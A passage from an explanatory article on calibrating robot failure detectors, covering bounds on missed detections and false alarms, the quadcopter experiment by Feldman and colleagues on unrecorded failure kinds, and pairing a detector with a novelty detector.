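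If a team bounds both the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate, and knows how often runs fail, it can calculate the minimum share of alarms that are correct. About 58% of these simulated runs failed, so targets of 20% and 35% guarantee that at least 71% of alarms are correct. If only 5% of runs failed, the same targets would guarantee that at least 8% of alarms are correct.

### Failures nobody has recorded

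A miss bound from recorded failures doesn't cover a new kind of failure. If a fraction u of future failures are of a kind absent from the records, and the rest resemble the recorded ones, the miss rate can be as high as

(1 − u) × m + u.

With m = 5% and u = 10%, this is 14.5%. More recordings of the old kinds would reduce m but leave u unchanged.

Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where the quadcopter started, which determined the obstacles it tended to hit. They set a 5% limit on misses and calibrated on 25 crashes from flights that all began in one half of the room. The miss rate rose well above 5% as more test flights began in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights had started there, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of the mix of starting points in testing. The miss rate can therefore stay near the limit when some kinds of failure become more or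 less common, provided the records include every kind. Feldman and colleagues also give a formula for the increase in misses, but using it requires knowing how common the unrecorded failures will be.

The choice of score affects whether the detector catches these failures. A detector that looks for similarity to past crashes will probably miss a crash in unfamiliar surroundings. Reconstruction error may be high there, but not reliably, as the foggy images that scored as normal show.

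There is still a good case for calling this a solution to missed detections. It bounds the error that causes harm, works with any score and needs only dozens of examples. It also uses actual failures, so a strange but harmless scene doesn't count as a missed detection. A warehouse robot that drops objects every day will supply plenty of examples, and its operator can recalibrate whenever the objects change. The bound doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a team can collect extra failures as long as the mix stays realistic.

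Calibrating on recorded failures is hardest to justify where failures are rare and severe. A car manufacturer can't collect 99 fatal crashes to calibrate a detector, so it would have to use simulated or staged ones, and the rank proof doesn't guarantee that real crashes would have similar scores. Engineers also fix the failures they know about, so the old records become less representative and the remaining failures are more likely to be ones nobody anticipated.

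The method can therefore bound missed detections for a stable system whose failures are frequent and do little harm, but not for new kinds of failure. A team can run a detector calibrated on failures alongside a novelty detector calibrated on normal runs, and respond to an alarm from either. The miss bound for familiar kinds of failure still holds, because extra alarms can't cause misses, and the novelty detector adds at most ε to the false-alarm rate. The novelty detector may also catch some unfamiliar failures, but at no guaranteed rate.
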